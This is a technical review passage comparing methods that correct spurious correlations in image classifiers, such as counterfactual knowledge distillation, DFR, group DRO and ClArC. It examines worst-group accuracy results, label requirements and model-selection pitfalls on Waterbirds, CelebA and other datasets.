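Most of the scores so far come from papers that used their own networks, prompts and tuning, so it is hard to tell how much of a difference comes from the method. An April 2026 study by Delzer and Bender applies five corrections to the same biased classifiers. DFR and group DRO use group labels to rebalance training, P-ClArC and RR-ClArC use them to estimate a direction for the cue, and counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) generates new images. Most of the study's minority groups have eight images, far fewer than in the usual benchmarks. Waterbirds, for example, has 56 images of waterbirds on land.

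### Nine biased classifiers

| Dataset | Class | Spurious attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Squares | Brightness of a small red square | Brightness of the background |
| CelebA Smiling | Smiling or not | Opacity of an added watermark |
| CelebA Blond | Blond or not | Gender |
| Camelyon17 | Tumour or healthy tissue | Hospital, visible as a colour cast |
| Follicles | Growth stage of a follicle in a rat's ovary | Size of the follicle |

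The first four datasets each come in two versions. In the symmetric version, 98% of the images in each class have the attribute value associated with that class, which leaves two small groups. In the asymmetric version, only one class has this imbalance and the other is split evenly between the attribute values, so there is one small group. Every version has 800 training and 200 validation images, so each small group has eight training and two validation images. Follicles keeps its natural proportions, with 1,507 images in total and 93 training images in its smallest group.

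Delzer and Bender trained one ResNet-18 from scratch with ERM on each of the nine versions. The resulting classifiers were badly biased. On symmetric Squares, the network correctly classified every training image but only 1.8% of the test images in its worst group.

Eight images are few enough to share features by chance. Hackstein and Bender (2025), in *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations*, calculate the probability that an unrelated feature, present in half of all images, is either present in all n images of a small class or absent from all of them. It is 2^(1−n), or 1 in 128 for eight images. If the 512 features that enter a ResNet-18's last layer behaved this way, about four would be constant across the eight images by chance. A classifier or a concept direction fitted to these images could pick up any of the four.

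Delzer and Bender chose this setting because medical datasets are often small, and because DFR and group DRO had already done well where minority groups had hundreds of images. Their results therefore apply when minority images are scarce, and do not contradict the earlier scores on Waterbirds and CelebA.

### Counterfactual knowledge distillation

Bender, Anders and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation*, introduced CFKD. A counterfactual here is an edited copy of an image, changed as little as possible but enough to flip the classifier's answer. In Delzer and Bender's version, the method works as follows:

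1. Train an image generator on the same biased data as the classifier, and use it to make four counterfactuals of every training and validation image.
2. Ask a teacher, either a person or another model, which class each counterfactual belongs to.
3. If the teacher agrees that the class has changed, discard the image. If the teacher still sees the original class, the flip was false, so add the image to the data with its original label.
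4. Refit the classifier's last layer on the enlarged dataset.

In symmetric CelebA Smiling, for example, most smiling faces have an opaque watermark. Fading the watermark alone may make the classifier predict "not smiling", although the person is still smiling. The teacher labels the edited image "smiling", and it is added to the training set as a smiling face with a faint watermark, which is one of the two rare groups. True flips, in which the edit does change whether the person is smiling, mostly belong to the large groups, so adding them would make the imbalance worse.

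CFKD does not need group labels, and nobody has to name the cue in advance. It can work even when a minority group is empty, because it generates the missing images. CFKD uses feedback accuracy to choose when to stop. This is the share of counterfactuals from validation images that the teacher accepts as real changes of class. Validation accuracy is a poor guide because the validation images have the same bias as the training images.

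The generator has to produce visible, plausible changes rather than noise that fools the network. Delzer and Bender used the Smooth Counterfactual Explorer, which follows the gradients of a smoothed copy of the classifier, is designed to edit one feature at a time, and blocks edits it has already made to the same image. In their 2025 paper, Bender and colleagues found that it raised average accuracy over the four groups of symmetric Camelyon17 from 55.3% to 78.7%, while none of three older generators improved on the uncorrected classifier. The explorer's speed was later measured at about 0.02 images per second on one data-centre GPU. At that rate, 4,000 counterfactuals would take more than two days, whereas P-ClArC usually needed a minute or two of fine-tuning.

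### Worst-group accuracy with true group labels

The next table gives worst-group accuracy on test images. DFR, group DRO and both ClArC methods had true group labels for the training and validation images.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | CFKD | RR-ClArC | Group DRO | P-ClArC | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 1.8% | 88.3% | 53.6% | 50.3% | 37.3% | 4.8% |
| Squares, asymmetric | 12.0% | 78.0% | 81.0% | 58.8% | 63.0% | 50.0% |
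| Smiling, symmetric | 7.3% | 51.2% | 32.6% | 4.8% | 27.6% | 34.1% |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 1.0% | 84.4% | 65.4% | 42.7% | 14.3% | 1.5% |
| Blond, symmetric | 38.2% | 52.1% | 55.8% | 39.4% | 38.8% | 35.8% |
| Blond, asymmetric | 40.6% | 67.9% | 66.1% | 43.0% | 55.8% | 41.8% |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 9.2% | 45.9% | 68.7% | 53.9% | 62.6% | 23.0% |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 42.1% | 36.2% | 54.9% | 75.6% | 65.3% | 60.5% |
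| Follicles | 48.1% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 70.8% |
| Mean of the nine | 22.3% | 63.4% | 60.5% | 48.4% | 47.9% | 35.8% |

CFKD has the highest mean, but its lead over RR-ClArC is not reliable. Each method beats the other on four datasets, and they tie on Follicles. The differences range from 35 points in favour of CFKD to 23 in favour of RR-ClArC, so the mean difference of 2.9 points has a standard error of about six points. CFKD has a larger lead on average accuracy over the four groups, which Delzer and Bender treat as their main measure, with a mean of 84.1% compared with 78.9% for RR-ClArC, 75.2% for P-ClArC, 71.3% for group DRO and 68.8% for DFR.

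Delzer and Bender conclude that the three methods based on explaining the model generally outperform the other two. The worst-group accuracies support this for RR-ClArC, which beats group DRO on seven datasets and loses on one, but not for P-ClArC, which wins on four and loses on four. CFKD neither estimates nor removes a concept direction, and its last step is much the same as DFR's. The evidence here for using concept directions therefore comes from RR-ClArC, which retrains the network to ignore the direction, and not from P-ClArC's projection.

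The clearest exception is asymmetric Camelyon17, where Group DRO leads with 75.6% and CFKD scores 36.2%, below the uncorrected network. Delzer and Bender inspected the generated tissue images but could not find the fault. They note that judging such images takes a specialist, which makes CFKD's failures hard to diagnose.

Some of the smaller differences are probably due to chance. On Follicles, 70.8% and 66.7% correspond to 17 and 16 correct answers out of 24, so DFR's lead may come from a single image. The smallest test group in CelebA Blond has 165 images, which gives a sampling error of nearly four percentage points, about the same as RR-ClArC's lead over CFKD on the symmetric version.

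### Labels from Spectral Relevance Analysis

Outside a benchmark, someone has to produce the group labels. Delzer and Bender tried to do this with Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which clusters attribution maps. They got usable labels for five of the nine datasets, but for neither version of CelebA Blond.

The labels were almost perfect on Squares, where the cue is simple, but much worse on symmetric CelebA Smiling. There, SpRAy put 30 faces in the group of people who were not smiling but had an opaque watermark, and only six (20%) belonged there. The true group had ten faces. The original work on SpRAy also used a watermark as an example of what the method can find, but that watermark was either present or absent, while this one varies continuously in opacity.

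In other cases, SpRAy found a different pattern. On Camelyon17, it separated images with a black bar along one side, which by chance appeared in only one class. On CelebA Blond, it often grouped faces by background colour. Both patterns may reflect real faults in the classifier, so finding them could help someone who wants to know what it relies on. But they do not provide the labels needed to correct for hospital or gender.

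Even the usable labels took a lot of expert work. Standard clustering algorithms almost never separated the groups correctly, so Delzer and Bender plotted the results in two dimensions and drew the clusters by hand. They also had to search for the right network layer, an intermediate one for Squares but one of the last for the other datasets. They knew what the cue was, and doubt that someone who didn't could get the same labels. This makes their negative finding about SpRAy one of the study's strongest, at least for groups this small.

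The next table compares mean worst-group accuracy with the two kinds of label on the five datasets that have both.

| Method | True labels | SpRAy labels |
|---|---|---|
| DFR | 44.0% | 38.6% |
| Group DRO | 51.2% | 48.7% |
| P-ClArC | 52.0% | 41.1% |
| RR-ClArC | 57.8% | 48.4% |

CFKD, which uses neither, scores 64.1% on the same five. With SpRAy labels, RR-ClArC loses its advantage over group DRO.

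Wrong labels explain only part of these changes. On asymmetric Squares, at least 98% of the labels in every group were correct, yet P-ClArC fell from 63.0% to 32.2%. On symmetric Squares, with two wrong labels in one small group and hardly any elsewhere, RR-ClArC rose from 53.6% to 75.2%. Most strangely, group DRO scored 4.8% on symmetric CelebA Smiling with true labels and 40.8% with the poor ones. Because nearly identical runs can differ this much, no single cell in either comparison is very reliable.

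JTT, Concept DRO and PPA all infer groups without SpRAy, so Delzer and Bender go too far in writing that it seems to have no broadly applicable alternative. A more recent detector, *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, found 70.4% of the minority images in the Waterbirds training set, and 36.6% of the images it marked were minority images. It would be less precise with rarer groups. At the same detection rates, in a symmetric training set of 800 images, it would mark about 11 of the 16 minority images and 42 others, so only about a fifth of the marked images would be minority images.

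### Choosing a model with two validation images

All the methods except CFKD chose their settings by average accuracy over the four validation groups. Accuracy on a group of two images can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. If a corrected model's true accuracy is 50% on each of the two minority groups, it has a 1 in 16 chance of classifying all four minority validation images correctly. If a search includes 50 such models with independent errors, there is a 96% chance that at least one of them classifies all four correctly.

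Real searches are less extreme because models with similar settings make similar errors, but a search can still cover many settings. For P-ClArC, Delzer and Bender varied the layer, the class used to estimate the direction, the type of CAV and the way of pooling activations, giving up to 156 combinations. For RR-ClArC, they also varied the form of the penalty and its strength, which ranged from 0.1 to 10 million. Group DRO and DFR had few settings to tune, so there were fewer chances to pick a model that scored well by luck.

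The search often missed the best model. On asymmetric CelebA Blond, validation accuracy was highest when P-ClArC projected after the first layer, but test accuracy was highest when it projected after the sixth. On Follicles, the chosen P-ClArC model used classifier weights as its CAV and averaged 76.6% over the four groups. A pattern CAV with otherwise the same settings would have averaged 81.1%.

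For RR-ClArC on symmetric CelebA Smiling, label errors did more harm in model selection than in finding the cue's direction. With SpRAy labels, the chosen model averaged 57.0% over the four groups, compared with 68.7% with true labels. But the model ranked twelfth on validation would have done about as well as the one chosen with true labels. The noisy labels had still given a good enough direction for the cue, but errors among the few labelled validation images kept the model that used it well from being selected.

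In the symmetric datasets, choosing a model by overall accuracy would favour the most biased one, because a classifier that follows only the cue scores 98% on validation images. Overall accuracy does have a smaller sampling error than worst-group accuracy. *ShakyPrepend* (2026), a paper on learning for many groups at once, recommends choosing by it when validation data are scarce, after finding that tuning for the worst group could even raise that group's loss. More minority images in the validation set would help, but someone would have to find and label them.

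### Unequal data and training

DFR normally uses held-out images, but Delzer and Bender gave it a balanced subset of the training images, with eight from each group on every dataset except Follicles. Holding out images would have weakened the starting network for every method, and giving DFR extra images would have been unfair to the other methods. But the networks had usually already fitted these 32 images, so the loss was close to zero and there was little left to correct. Delzer and Bender also continued training the old last layer without regularization, while Kirichenko and colleagues discard it and fit a new one with a penalty on the weights.

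The results fit this explanation. On symmetric CelebA Smiling and Follicles, the original network still misclassified at least half of the training images in its worst group. DFR raised worst-group accuracy by 27 and 23 points on these two datasets, and by an average of 10 points on the other seven.

Delzer and Bender's own CFKD result makes another of their explanations unlikely, namely that DFR did badly on Squares because the last layer is the wrong place to separate two simple brightness cues. CFKD also refitted only the last layer, yet it raised worst-group accuracy on symmetric Squares to 88.3%, compared with 4.8% for DFR. The last layer therefore had the information it needed, but DFR lacked suitable images to fit it. The study shows that reusing eight memorized images per group works badly, but it gives little evidence about how DFR would perform with fresh ones.

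Group DRO normally trains a network from the start, but here it began from the finished biased network so that every method would correct the same model. Where that network had already fitted its minority images, group DRO had little error to correct at first. Delzer and Bender used the usual strong weight decay, and some runs took more than a thousand epochs. RR-ClArC also started from the biased network, so the comparison between them is fair for repairing an existing model. RR-ClArC's lead does not establish that it would beat group DRO trained in the usual way.

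CFKD had the largest advantage. Its teacher was an oracle, a second network trained on a version of the data with equal numbers of images in every group. Delzer and Bender used it in place of a human expert so that they could run many experiments and others could repeat them. They assume that an expert could classify such images accurately, including those from minority groups. But in 2023, Bender and colleagues called an oracle unsuitable for real use, because anyone with the data to train one should train the classifier on that data instead. The other methods learned about the minority groups from a few images, while CFKD's teacher could learn from many more. Hackstein and Bender's experiments on class imbalance also used oracles, so they do not show how CFKD performs without one.

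There is some evidence that people can do the teacher's job. In the 2025 paper, Bender and colleagues found that a human teacher improved a classifier on Squares, though less than the oracle did, while a teacher that answered at random reduced the classifier to chance accuracy. However, Squares is about the easiest dataset to judge by eye. A person would also have to judge up to 4,000 pictures, four counterfactuals for each of 1,000 images, while the other methods need attribute labels for only the 1,000 images.

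The authors also have a stake in the result. Bender was the first author of the paper that introduced CFKD, and both worked on the 2025 paper that extended it. The 2025 paper reports exactly the same group averages for CFKD, group DRO and P-ClArC on the five datasets the two studies share, so it cannot count as a second confirmation. Only DFR's figures differ much, by up to nine points. The results may still be right, and the study reports CFKD's failure on Camelyon17, but it is not an independent test of CFKD, even though it is a reproducibility study. It supports the narrower claim that when minority images are very scarce and a reliable teacher is available, generating more of them can help more than reweighting the few that exist.

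*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, October 2026) compares CFKD with projection more directly. Both methods start from a linear classifier on the embeddings of a frozen network. Projection removes the spurious direction from the embeddings and refits the classifier. CFKD uses pictures made by shifting embeddings along individual directions and decoding them. Measured by average accuracy over the groups, projection removed 53.4% of the classifier's error on Squares and 22.6% on CelebA Blond, while CFKD removed 84.7% and 70.6%. The paper attributes the difference to the embedding carrying the cue in several directions. Projecting out one direction leaves the others, whereas training with the pictures makes the classifier ignore the cue wherever it appears. These results come from single runs, and CFKD again had an oracle.

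The same paper tests a less laborious teacher, a person who looks at a sheet of examples and gives one verdict per direction instead of one per image. With a ResNet-18, this removed 80.1% of the error on Squares, compared with 79.2% for the oracle. On CelebA Blond, it removed 20.9%, compared with 32.7%. The human teacher does considerably worse where the cue is complex, but CFKD evidently keeps some of its benefit without the oracle.

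Unlike Waterbirds, none of Delzer and Bender's datasets has a natural scene as its cue. Bender and colleagues include a dataset with such a cue, made up of photographs of crocodiles and lizards in different surroundings. On this dataset, RR-ClArC removed 10.7% of the error and group DRO removed 5.4%, while DFR had no effect and P-ClArC increased the error by 5.0%. CFKD removed 16.3%, but this raised average accuracy over the groups only from 57% to 64%.

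## What the worst-group scores show once supervision is counted

Delzer and Bender applied every method to the same biased networks. But for Waterbirds and CelebA, most repairs have scores only from their own papers, so comparing them means combining results from experiments that differ in model, prompts and tuning.

The two tables below order the main repairs by how much information about the spurious attribute went into each result, from least to most. That information includes labels researchers used to choose features, layers, thresholds or a training epoch, as well as labels used to fit a model. "Before" is the score of the unrepaired classifier, either zero-shot CLIP or a network trained with ERM, and a dash means that score is uncertain. CLIP models marked LAION-2B were trained on a public collection of about two billion captioned images instead of OpenAI's private one. The rows for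 these models come from *Label-Free Mitigation of Spurious Correlations in VLMs using Sparse Autoencoders*, except TIE* on CelebA, which comes from Lu and colleagues. SEG-MIL-CBM, explained below, comes from *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (Eisenberg, Rozner and colleagues, 2025).

**Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds**

| Attribute information | Method | Backbone | Before | After |
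|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | DIAL+ | ViT-L/14, LAION-2B | 31.9% | 69.2% |
| Language model's guess | RoboShot | ViT-L/14, LAION-2B | 31.9% | 45.2% |
| Language model's guess | PRISM | CLIP ViT-L/14 | – | 84.2% |
| Name | Ideal words | ViT-L/14, LAION-2B | 31.9% | 64.2% |
| Name | TIE* | ViT-L/14, LAION-2B | 31.9% | 61.6% |
| Name | DIAL | ViT-L/14, LAION-2B | 31.9% | 68.7% |
| Name; group scores guided one setting | Calibrated projection | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 45.3% | 68.8% |
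| Name; a person picks the heads | Ablating location heads | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 47.7% | 72.9% |
| 100 example pictures | Concept DRO | Ordinary classifier | 62.6% | 88.8% |
| Bird outlines, to choose settings | Gradient-scored concepts | ResNet-18, ImageNet | 45.9% | 63.8% |
| Validation labels, to choose settings | JTT | ResNet-50, ImageNet | 72.6% | 86.7% |
| Validation labels, to choose settings | SEG-MIL-CBM | ResNet-50 | 60.0% | 72.0% |
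| Validation labels, to choose settings | PPA | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 65.9% | 87.2% |
| Labels, to choose heads | Locate-Then-Correct | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 44.5% | 74.6% |
| Labels, to choose features, layer and threshold | Zeroing SAE features | CLIP ViT-B/32 | 22.4% | 36.6% |
| Validation labels, to fit the last layer | DFR | ResNet-50, ImageNet | 74.9% | 92.9% |
| Labels, to fit the last layer | DFR, run by Dai and Joshi | CLIP ViT | 72.3% | 85.7% |
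| Training and validation labels | Group DRO | ResNet-50, ImageNet | 63.7% | 91.4% |
| Training and validation labels | Group DRO, run by You and colleagues | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 57.9% | 90.8% |
| Label for every test image | TIE | ViT-L/14, LAION-2B | 31.9% | 78.8% |

**Worst-group accuracy on CelebA**

| Attribute information | Method | Backbone | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | DIAL+ | ViT-L/14, LAION-2B | 73.4% | 85.2% |
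| Language model's guess | RoboShot | ViT-L/14, LAION-2B | 73.4% | 82.6% |
| Language model's guess | PRISM | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 72.8% | 84.0% |
| Name | Ideal words | ViT-L/14, LAION-2B | 73.4% | 76.7% |
| Name | TIE* | ViT-L/14, LAION-2B | 73.4% | 82.0% |
| Name | DIAL | ViT-L/14, LAION-2B | 73.4% | 85.2% |
| Name; group scores guided one setting | Calibrated projection | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 72.8% | 76.1% |
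| 100 example pictures | Concept DRO | Ordinary classifier | 47.7% | 88.0% |
| None; settings from Waterbirds | Gradient-scored concepts | ResNet-50 | 43.4% | 53.8% |
| Group labels, to choose a phrase | Clarify, average participant | CLIP ResNet-50 | 65.8% | 83.7% |
| Validation labels, to choose settings | JTT | ResNet-50, ImageNet | 47.2% | 81.1% |
| Validation labels, to choose settings | PPA | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 28.3% | 90.4% |
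| Validation labels, to fit the last layer | DFR | ResNet-50, ImageNet | 46.9% | 88.3% |
| Labels, to fit the last layer | DFR, run by Dai and Joshi | CLIP ViT | 47.2% | 89.4% |
| Training and validation labels | Group DRO | ResNet-50, ImageNet | 47.8% | 88.9% |
| Training and validation labels | Group DRO, run by You and colleagues | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 23.3% | 88.3% |
| Label for every test image | TIE | ViT-L/14, LAION-2B | 73.4% | 84.6% |

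On Waterbirds, attribute labels improve worst-group accuracy much more when used to refit a classifier than when used to find something to delete. Locate-Then-Correct used labels to find 240 images with mismatched backgrounds and reached 74.6%. Idrissi and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on 224 images, balanced by group, and reached 89.1%. Among methods that use no attribute labels, Concept DRO comes closest to group DRO, but the prompts for its example pictures described the dataset's own scenes.

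On CelebA, DIAL+ is only about three points behind group DRO with the same architecture. The gap is small mostly because zero-shot CLIP already scores 73% before any repair, while ERM on CLIP's features scores between 23% and 47%. Avoiding training on the skewed dataset prevents more errors on blond men than most of the repairs correct.

Class labels, not attribute labels, account for part of the gap on Waterbirds. The text-based repairs use no class labels, while group DRO uses 4,795. ERM on CLIP ViT features, which uses the class labels but no information about the background, scored 57.9%, 65.9% and 72.3% in three papers, about the same range as most of the text-based repairs.

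### Different starting points

Zero-shot ViT-L/14 scores 45.3% on the worst group of Waterbirds in Chuang and colleagues' paper and 31.9% in the DIAL paper, which uses the LAION-2B weights. The weights alone don't explain the difference, because Zawish and Davy (2026) measured 50.8% with the same model and weights in *When Masking Helps or Hurts Robustness in Compressed CLIP*. Different prompts probably account for much of the variation, since small changes in wording can move the score by tens of points.

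Final worst-group accuracy depends on the starting accuracy. Calibrated projection raised it from 45.3% to 68.8% in one case and from 31.9% to 58.5% in another. The gains are similar (23.5 and 26.6 points), but the final scores differ by about ten points, more than the difference between many competing methods.

Tables that copy scores from elsewhere can therefore mislead. Zhu and colleagues list calibrated projection at 68.8% beside their own zero-shot score of 26.5%, which makes the gain look like 42 points. On CelebA with ResNet-50, they list it at 82.2% beside a zero-shot score of 55.0%, an apparent gain of 27 points. In the original experiment the classifier started at 75.9%, so the real gain was about 6 points.

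Some scores do not belong in these tables. Chen and colleagues report their transcoder's results for only the two groups on land, so its 71% is not a worst-group accuracy. Joseph and colleagues' 86.7% on CelebA is for predicting gender. Zhao, Li and colleagues used eyeglasses as the spurious attribute.

### Supervision missing from the papers' own tables

The DIAL paper's tables have columns for extra data, labels and language models, but none for a person who names the attribute. Calibrated projection, ideal words and DIAL therefore appear to need no extra input, although each needs someone to supply phrases such as "land background". Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues (2026) add that column in *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* and call the move from human experts to language models a "change of oracle".

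Labels used for tuning are easier to miss. Zhao and colleagues' table marks group information as "No" for JTT and D2CP, although both depended on validation labels for tuning. Eisenberg and colleagues keep group labels out of their training loss but use them to select the Waterbirds model.

BAR, a dataset of actions in unusual places, has no validation set, so Zhu and colleagues could not tune PPA with such labels and used the model from the last epoch. PPA scored 91.5% with ViT-L/14, against 89.0% for ERM, and 76.8% with ResNet-50, against 74.4% for zero-shot CLIP. Without tuning labels, PPA still improves on the best unrepaired classifier, but by only about 2.5 points. BAR also differs from Waterbirds in other ways, so the missing labels may not fully explain the smaller gain.

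Balanced images can also substitute for labels. Vitry and colleagues search for mistakes in images from the Waterbirds validation set, which has balanced backgrounds in the standard version, although they describe these images as having the same bias as the training data. Building such a set requires knowing the backgrounds, and a deployed classifier's own data would contain far fewer of the informative mistakes.

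### Weak baselines

Chuang and colleagues report that calibrated projection scores 68.8% on Waterbirds with ViT-L/14, compared with 51.9% and 65.9% for two versions of DFR. Both versions use CLIP's zero-shot predictions in place of group labels, and Chuang and colleagues took the DFR scores from an earlier paper that made this substitution. With true group labels, DFR on CLIP ViT features reaches 85.7% in Dai and Joshi's experiments and 89.7% in You and colleagues', which is 17 to 21 points above calibrated projection.

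Other baselines vary nearly as much between papers. For the contrastive adapter with CLIP's ResNet-50, You et al. list 69.9% on Waterbirds and 64.0% on CelebA, while Zhu et al. list 83.7% and 90.0%. Most of Zhu et al.'s figures for group DRO and DFR match You et al.'s to the decimal, so the two tables are not independent evidence about those methods.

Reported scores for group DRO with an ordinary ResNet-50 on Waterbirds range from 78.6% in Park and colleagues' table to the original result of 91.4%, and *BiasFlow* (2026) lists 88.8%. Even on a shared set of frozen features, the methods designed for robustness in *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* average from 63% to 95%, depending on the setting. A new method can look better than group DRO or only close to it, depending on which group DRO score it is compared with.

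### Concept removal and DFR on the same CLIP features

The fairest comparison comes from Dai and Joshi. They used photographs of scenery or bald celebrities to project spurious concepts out of CLIP's image embeddings, and also ran DFR with true group labels on the same embeddings. The table gives worst-group accuracy, then average accuracy, for CLIP's ViT.

| Classifier | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
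| ERM | 72.3% / 97.8% | 47.2% / 94.8% |
| ERM, general photographs removed | 82.4% / 95.0% | 79.4% / 86.2% |
| ERM, photograph matched to each image removed | 88.2% / 96.7% | 83.9% / 87.6% |
| DFR with group labels | 85.7% / 97.5% | 89.4% / 90.7% |

Removal without attribute labels came within about three points of DFR's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and about ten on CelebA. It also lowered average accuracy more than DFR did on both datasets. The gap on Waterbirds was wider with CLIP's ResNet, where removal using the same general photographs scored 62.8% and DFR scored 80.4%.

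Removal beat DFR only on Waterbirds with the ViT, and only when Dai and Joshi chose the photographs using each image's true background. Ten photographs of the same kind of scene gave 87.9%, almost as much as using the exact photograph behind the bird. Choosing the photographs requires a background label for every test image, and Dai and Joshi present these results as an upper limit. The experiment suggests that projection can work about as well as relabelling when the direction is right. Most repairs fall short because they do not estimate the direction accurately enough.

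ERM scored 91.1% when Dai and Joshi erased the backgrounds from the images themselves. Group DRO scores 90.8% on CLIP features with the backgrounds intact, so on this benchmark training with group labels works about as well as perfect background removal would.

### A concept bottleneck beside group DRO and DFR

One reason to accept a lower score is that a person can see what the model uses. A concept bottleneck model first scores an image on named concepts and then predicts the class from those scores. SEG-MIL-CBM does this separately for each part of the picture:

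1. CLIP picks the concepts in a fixed vocabulary that best match the image.
2. Two other pretrained models find those concepts in the picture and cut out the matching segments.
3. A network scores each segment on all the concepts, and a linear layer turns these into a score g_{i,y} for segment i and class y.
4. The final score for class y is Σᵢ α_{i,y} g_{i,y}, where the attention weights α_{i,y} are learned and add up to 1 over the segments.

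Because the final score is a sum over segments, a person can read off how much the bird and the lake each contributed. Eisenberg and colleagues compare it with other methods on Waterbirds:

| Method | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 60.0% | 97.3% |
| Label-free concept bottleneck | 54.6% | 81.8% |
| Post-hoc concept bottleneck | 57.9% | 80.6% |
| SALF-CBM, which also locates concepts | 65.1% | 78.9% |
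| SEG-MIL-CBM | 72.0% | 85.7% |
| Group DRO | 86.0% | 96.0% |
| DFR | 92.9% | 94.2% |

SEG-MIL-CBM has the highest worst-group score of the concept bottlenecks, but it is 14 points below group DRO and 21 below DFR. Eisenberg and colleagues acknowledge this gap and present it as a tradeoff for interpretability.

The loss in average accuracy is much smaller than the table suggests, because the averages appear to be weighted differently. The 97.3% for ERM comes from Sagawa and colleagues, who weight each group by its share of the training set. Eisenberg and colleagues report an average of 85.4% for one version of SEG-MIL-CBM, which matches a plain average over the test images when calculated from the group accuracies they publish. With Sagawa and colleagues' weights, that version would average about 95.5%.

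The concepts themselves seem to contribute little to the worst-group score. Removing the part of the loss that ties the units to CLIP's concepts gave a score of 72.0%, compared with 71.3% for the full model in the same experiment. Treating the whole image as one segment gave 68.7%. The model still uses the background. When Eisenberg and colleagues blanked out all the selected segments in 1,000 test images, the model classified more than 90% of each common group correctly from what was left, but only 30% and 35% of the two rare groups.

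The explanation locates the image regions that matter to a prediction more reliably than it names the concepts in them. Keeping only the highest-ranked segment preserved the prediction for 90.5% of images in a bird dataset, compared with 68.2% for a random segment. But ranking segments by attention alone, without the concept scores, did equally well. When Eisenberg and colleagues checked the displayed concepts against annotated bird features, the average precision was 18.4%, compared with 11.2% for random features.

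### Running costs and what remains in the network

Neither projecting class prompts nor DFR, which only replaces the last layer's weights, adds computation when the classifier is in use. SEG-MIL-CBM runs CLIP and two other large models on every new picture. Zawish and Davy's masking method, described below, took 55.2 milliseconds per image, or about 27.5 after they rewrote the slowest step, compared with 15.7 for plain CLIP.

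DFR and group DRO offer little to inspect, and their scores do not show whether the cue has been removed. *BiasFlow* tested this by freezing a ResNet-18 trained on CelebA with group DRO and fitting a new last layer on the ordinary skewed data. Worst-group accuracy fell from 86.3% to 40.7%, about the level of plain ERM. The earlier layers still encoded gender, which the original last layer had largely ignored. The bias is therefore likely to return when such a network is reused for another task. Belrose and colleagues found a similar weakness in linear erasure when they refitted a classifier on erased text embeddings.

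### Two cues at once

The UrbanCars dataset has two spurious attributes, the background and an object placed near the car. Mertia and colleagues trained a linear classifier on CLIP features and measured its accuracy on the combination of class, background and object where it was least accurate.

The classifier scored 38.7% without repair, 8.1% after RoboShot, 11.3% after PRISM-mini and 3.2% after PRISM. A language model can predict that certain cars appear with certain backgrounds, but it has little basis for predicting an object that the dataset's makers pasted in. When Mertia and colleagues supplied the correct names of both cues, PRISM rose to 17.7% and PRISM-mini to 21.0%, still well below the score without repair. Each score matches a whole number of correct images out of 62, so the sampling error is about six points, too small to explain these drops.

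Mertia and colleagues suggest that removing one cue leaves part of the other, because the two text directions have a cosine similarity of 0.58. This cannot fully explain PRISM-mini's result, because PRISM-mini projects out both directions, which removes everything in the plane they span, however much they overlap. A more likely explanation is that the methods remove class information. Even with the correct names, PRISM-mini lowered overall accuracy from 81.2% to 76.6%, and PRISM lowered it to 67.9%.

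Mertia and colleagues' own method does not need the cues to be named. It looks for pairs of training images that belong to different classes but have very similar embeddings. Of the pairs it selects, 94.8% share at least one cue, compared with 18.1% of all such pairs. It then learns a linear map that pushes the selected pairs apart, using only class labels. They report a worst-group accuracy of 81.18%, but their results give the same number as the unrepaired classifier's overall accuracy, so one of the two may be a copying error. In their results, the best competing method reaches 61.3%, so prior methods don't all fail on UrbanCars.

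Group labels can cover both cues if someone has noticed and labelled both. *BiasFlow* lists DFR at 78.1% on UrbanCars, but that score can't be compared directly because it comes from a different network, a ResNet-50.

### A cue behind the object and a cue on it

The spurious cue is in the background in Waterbirds, but in CelebA it is part of the person whose hair the model classifies. Zawish and Davy showed how much this matters by removing the background. Their method clusters an image's patches, keeps one cluster as the object, blanks out the rest and discards half of the patches to save computation. With ViT-L/14, worst-group accuracy rose from 50.8% to 67.3% on Waterbirds but fell from 79.6% to 64.7% on CelebA. Blanking without discarding patches gave almost the same results.

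A mask cannot separate gender from hair in a portrait, because a mask that keeps the face also keeps the gender cue and may remove the hair. The CelebA figures come from a smaller test set than the standard one, but that is unlikely to explain a 15-point drop.

Zawish and Davy propose a way to predict the effect before masking. They compare patches with a general prompt such as "a photo of a bird" and compute

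SIM = average over groups of (background similarity − object similarity)

A positive value means that the background matches the prompt better than the object does, and Zawish and Davy recommend masking only then. The sign agreed with the effect of masking on seven of eight datasets, but this test is largely circular because the sign mostly reflects what they already expected. Where they expected a background cue, they defined the object as the cluster that matches the prompt less well, and they reversed the rule for datasets such as CelebA.

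Another of their experiments supports the underlying idea without this problem. Keeping only the half of the patches most similar to the prompt lowered worst-group accuracy from 50.8% to 18.5% on Waterbirds, but only from 79.6% to 74.0% on CelebA. CLIP's text seems to match the scenery better than the bird on Waterbirds.

The difference also affects methods that search for concepts. On Waterbirds, the concepts flagged by Vitry and colleagues' method had an average correlation of 0.39 with the background label, compared with 0.15 for other concepts. On CelebA, the average correlations with gender were 0.16 for flagged concepts and 0.12 for others. Success on Waterbirds is therefore weak evidence that a method will handle a cue that is part of the object.

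### How far the two benchmarks generalize

Waterbirds and CelebA each have one known cue, with two values that can be described in a few words. This favours methods that need the cue's name and makes group labels easy to collect. The strongest argument for searching inside a model is that it might reveal cues nobody knew to label. These benchmarks hardly test that, since even researchers developing a method for unnamed cues on Waterbirds know what it should find.

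The gains are smaller on less tidy data. On FMoW, a set of satellite images with 62 classes of building or land use, the zero-shot classifier in the DIAL paper scored 18.1% in the worst region. DIAL reached 19.9%, DIAL+ 19.2% and TIE, the best of the repairs, 20.2%. DIAL therefore gained 1.8 points, compared with 37 on Waterbirds with the same kind of model.

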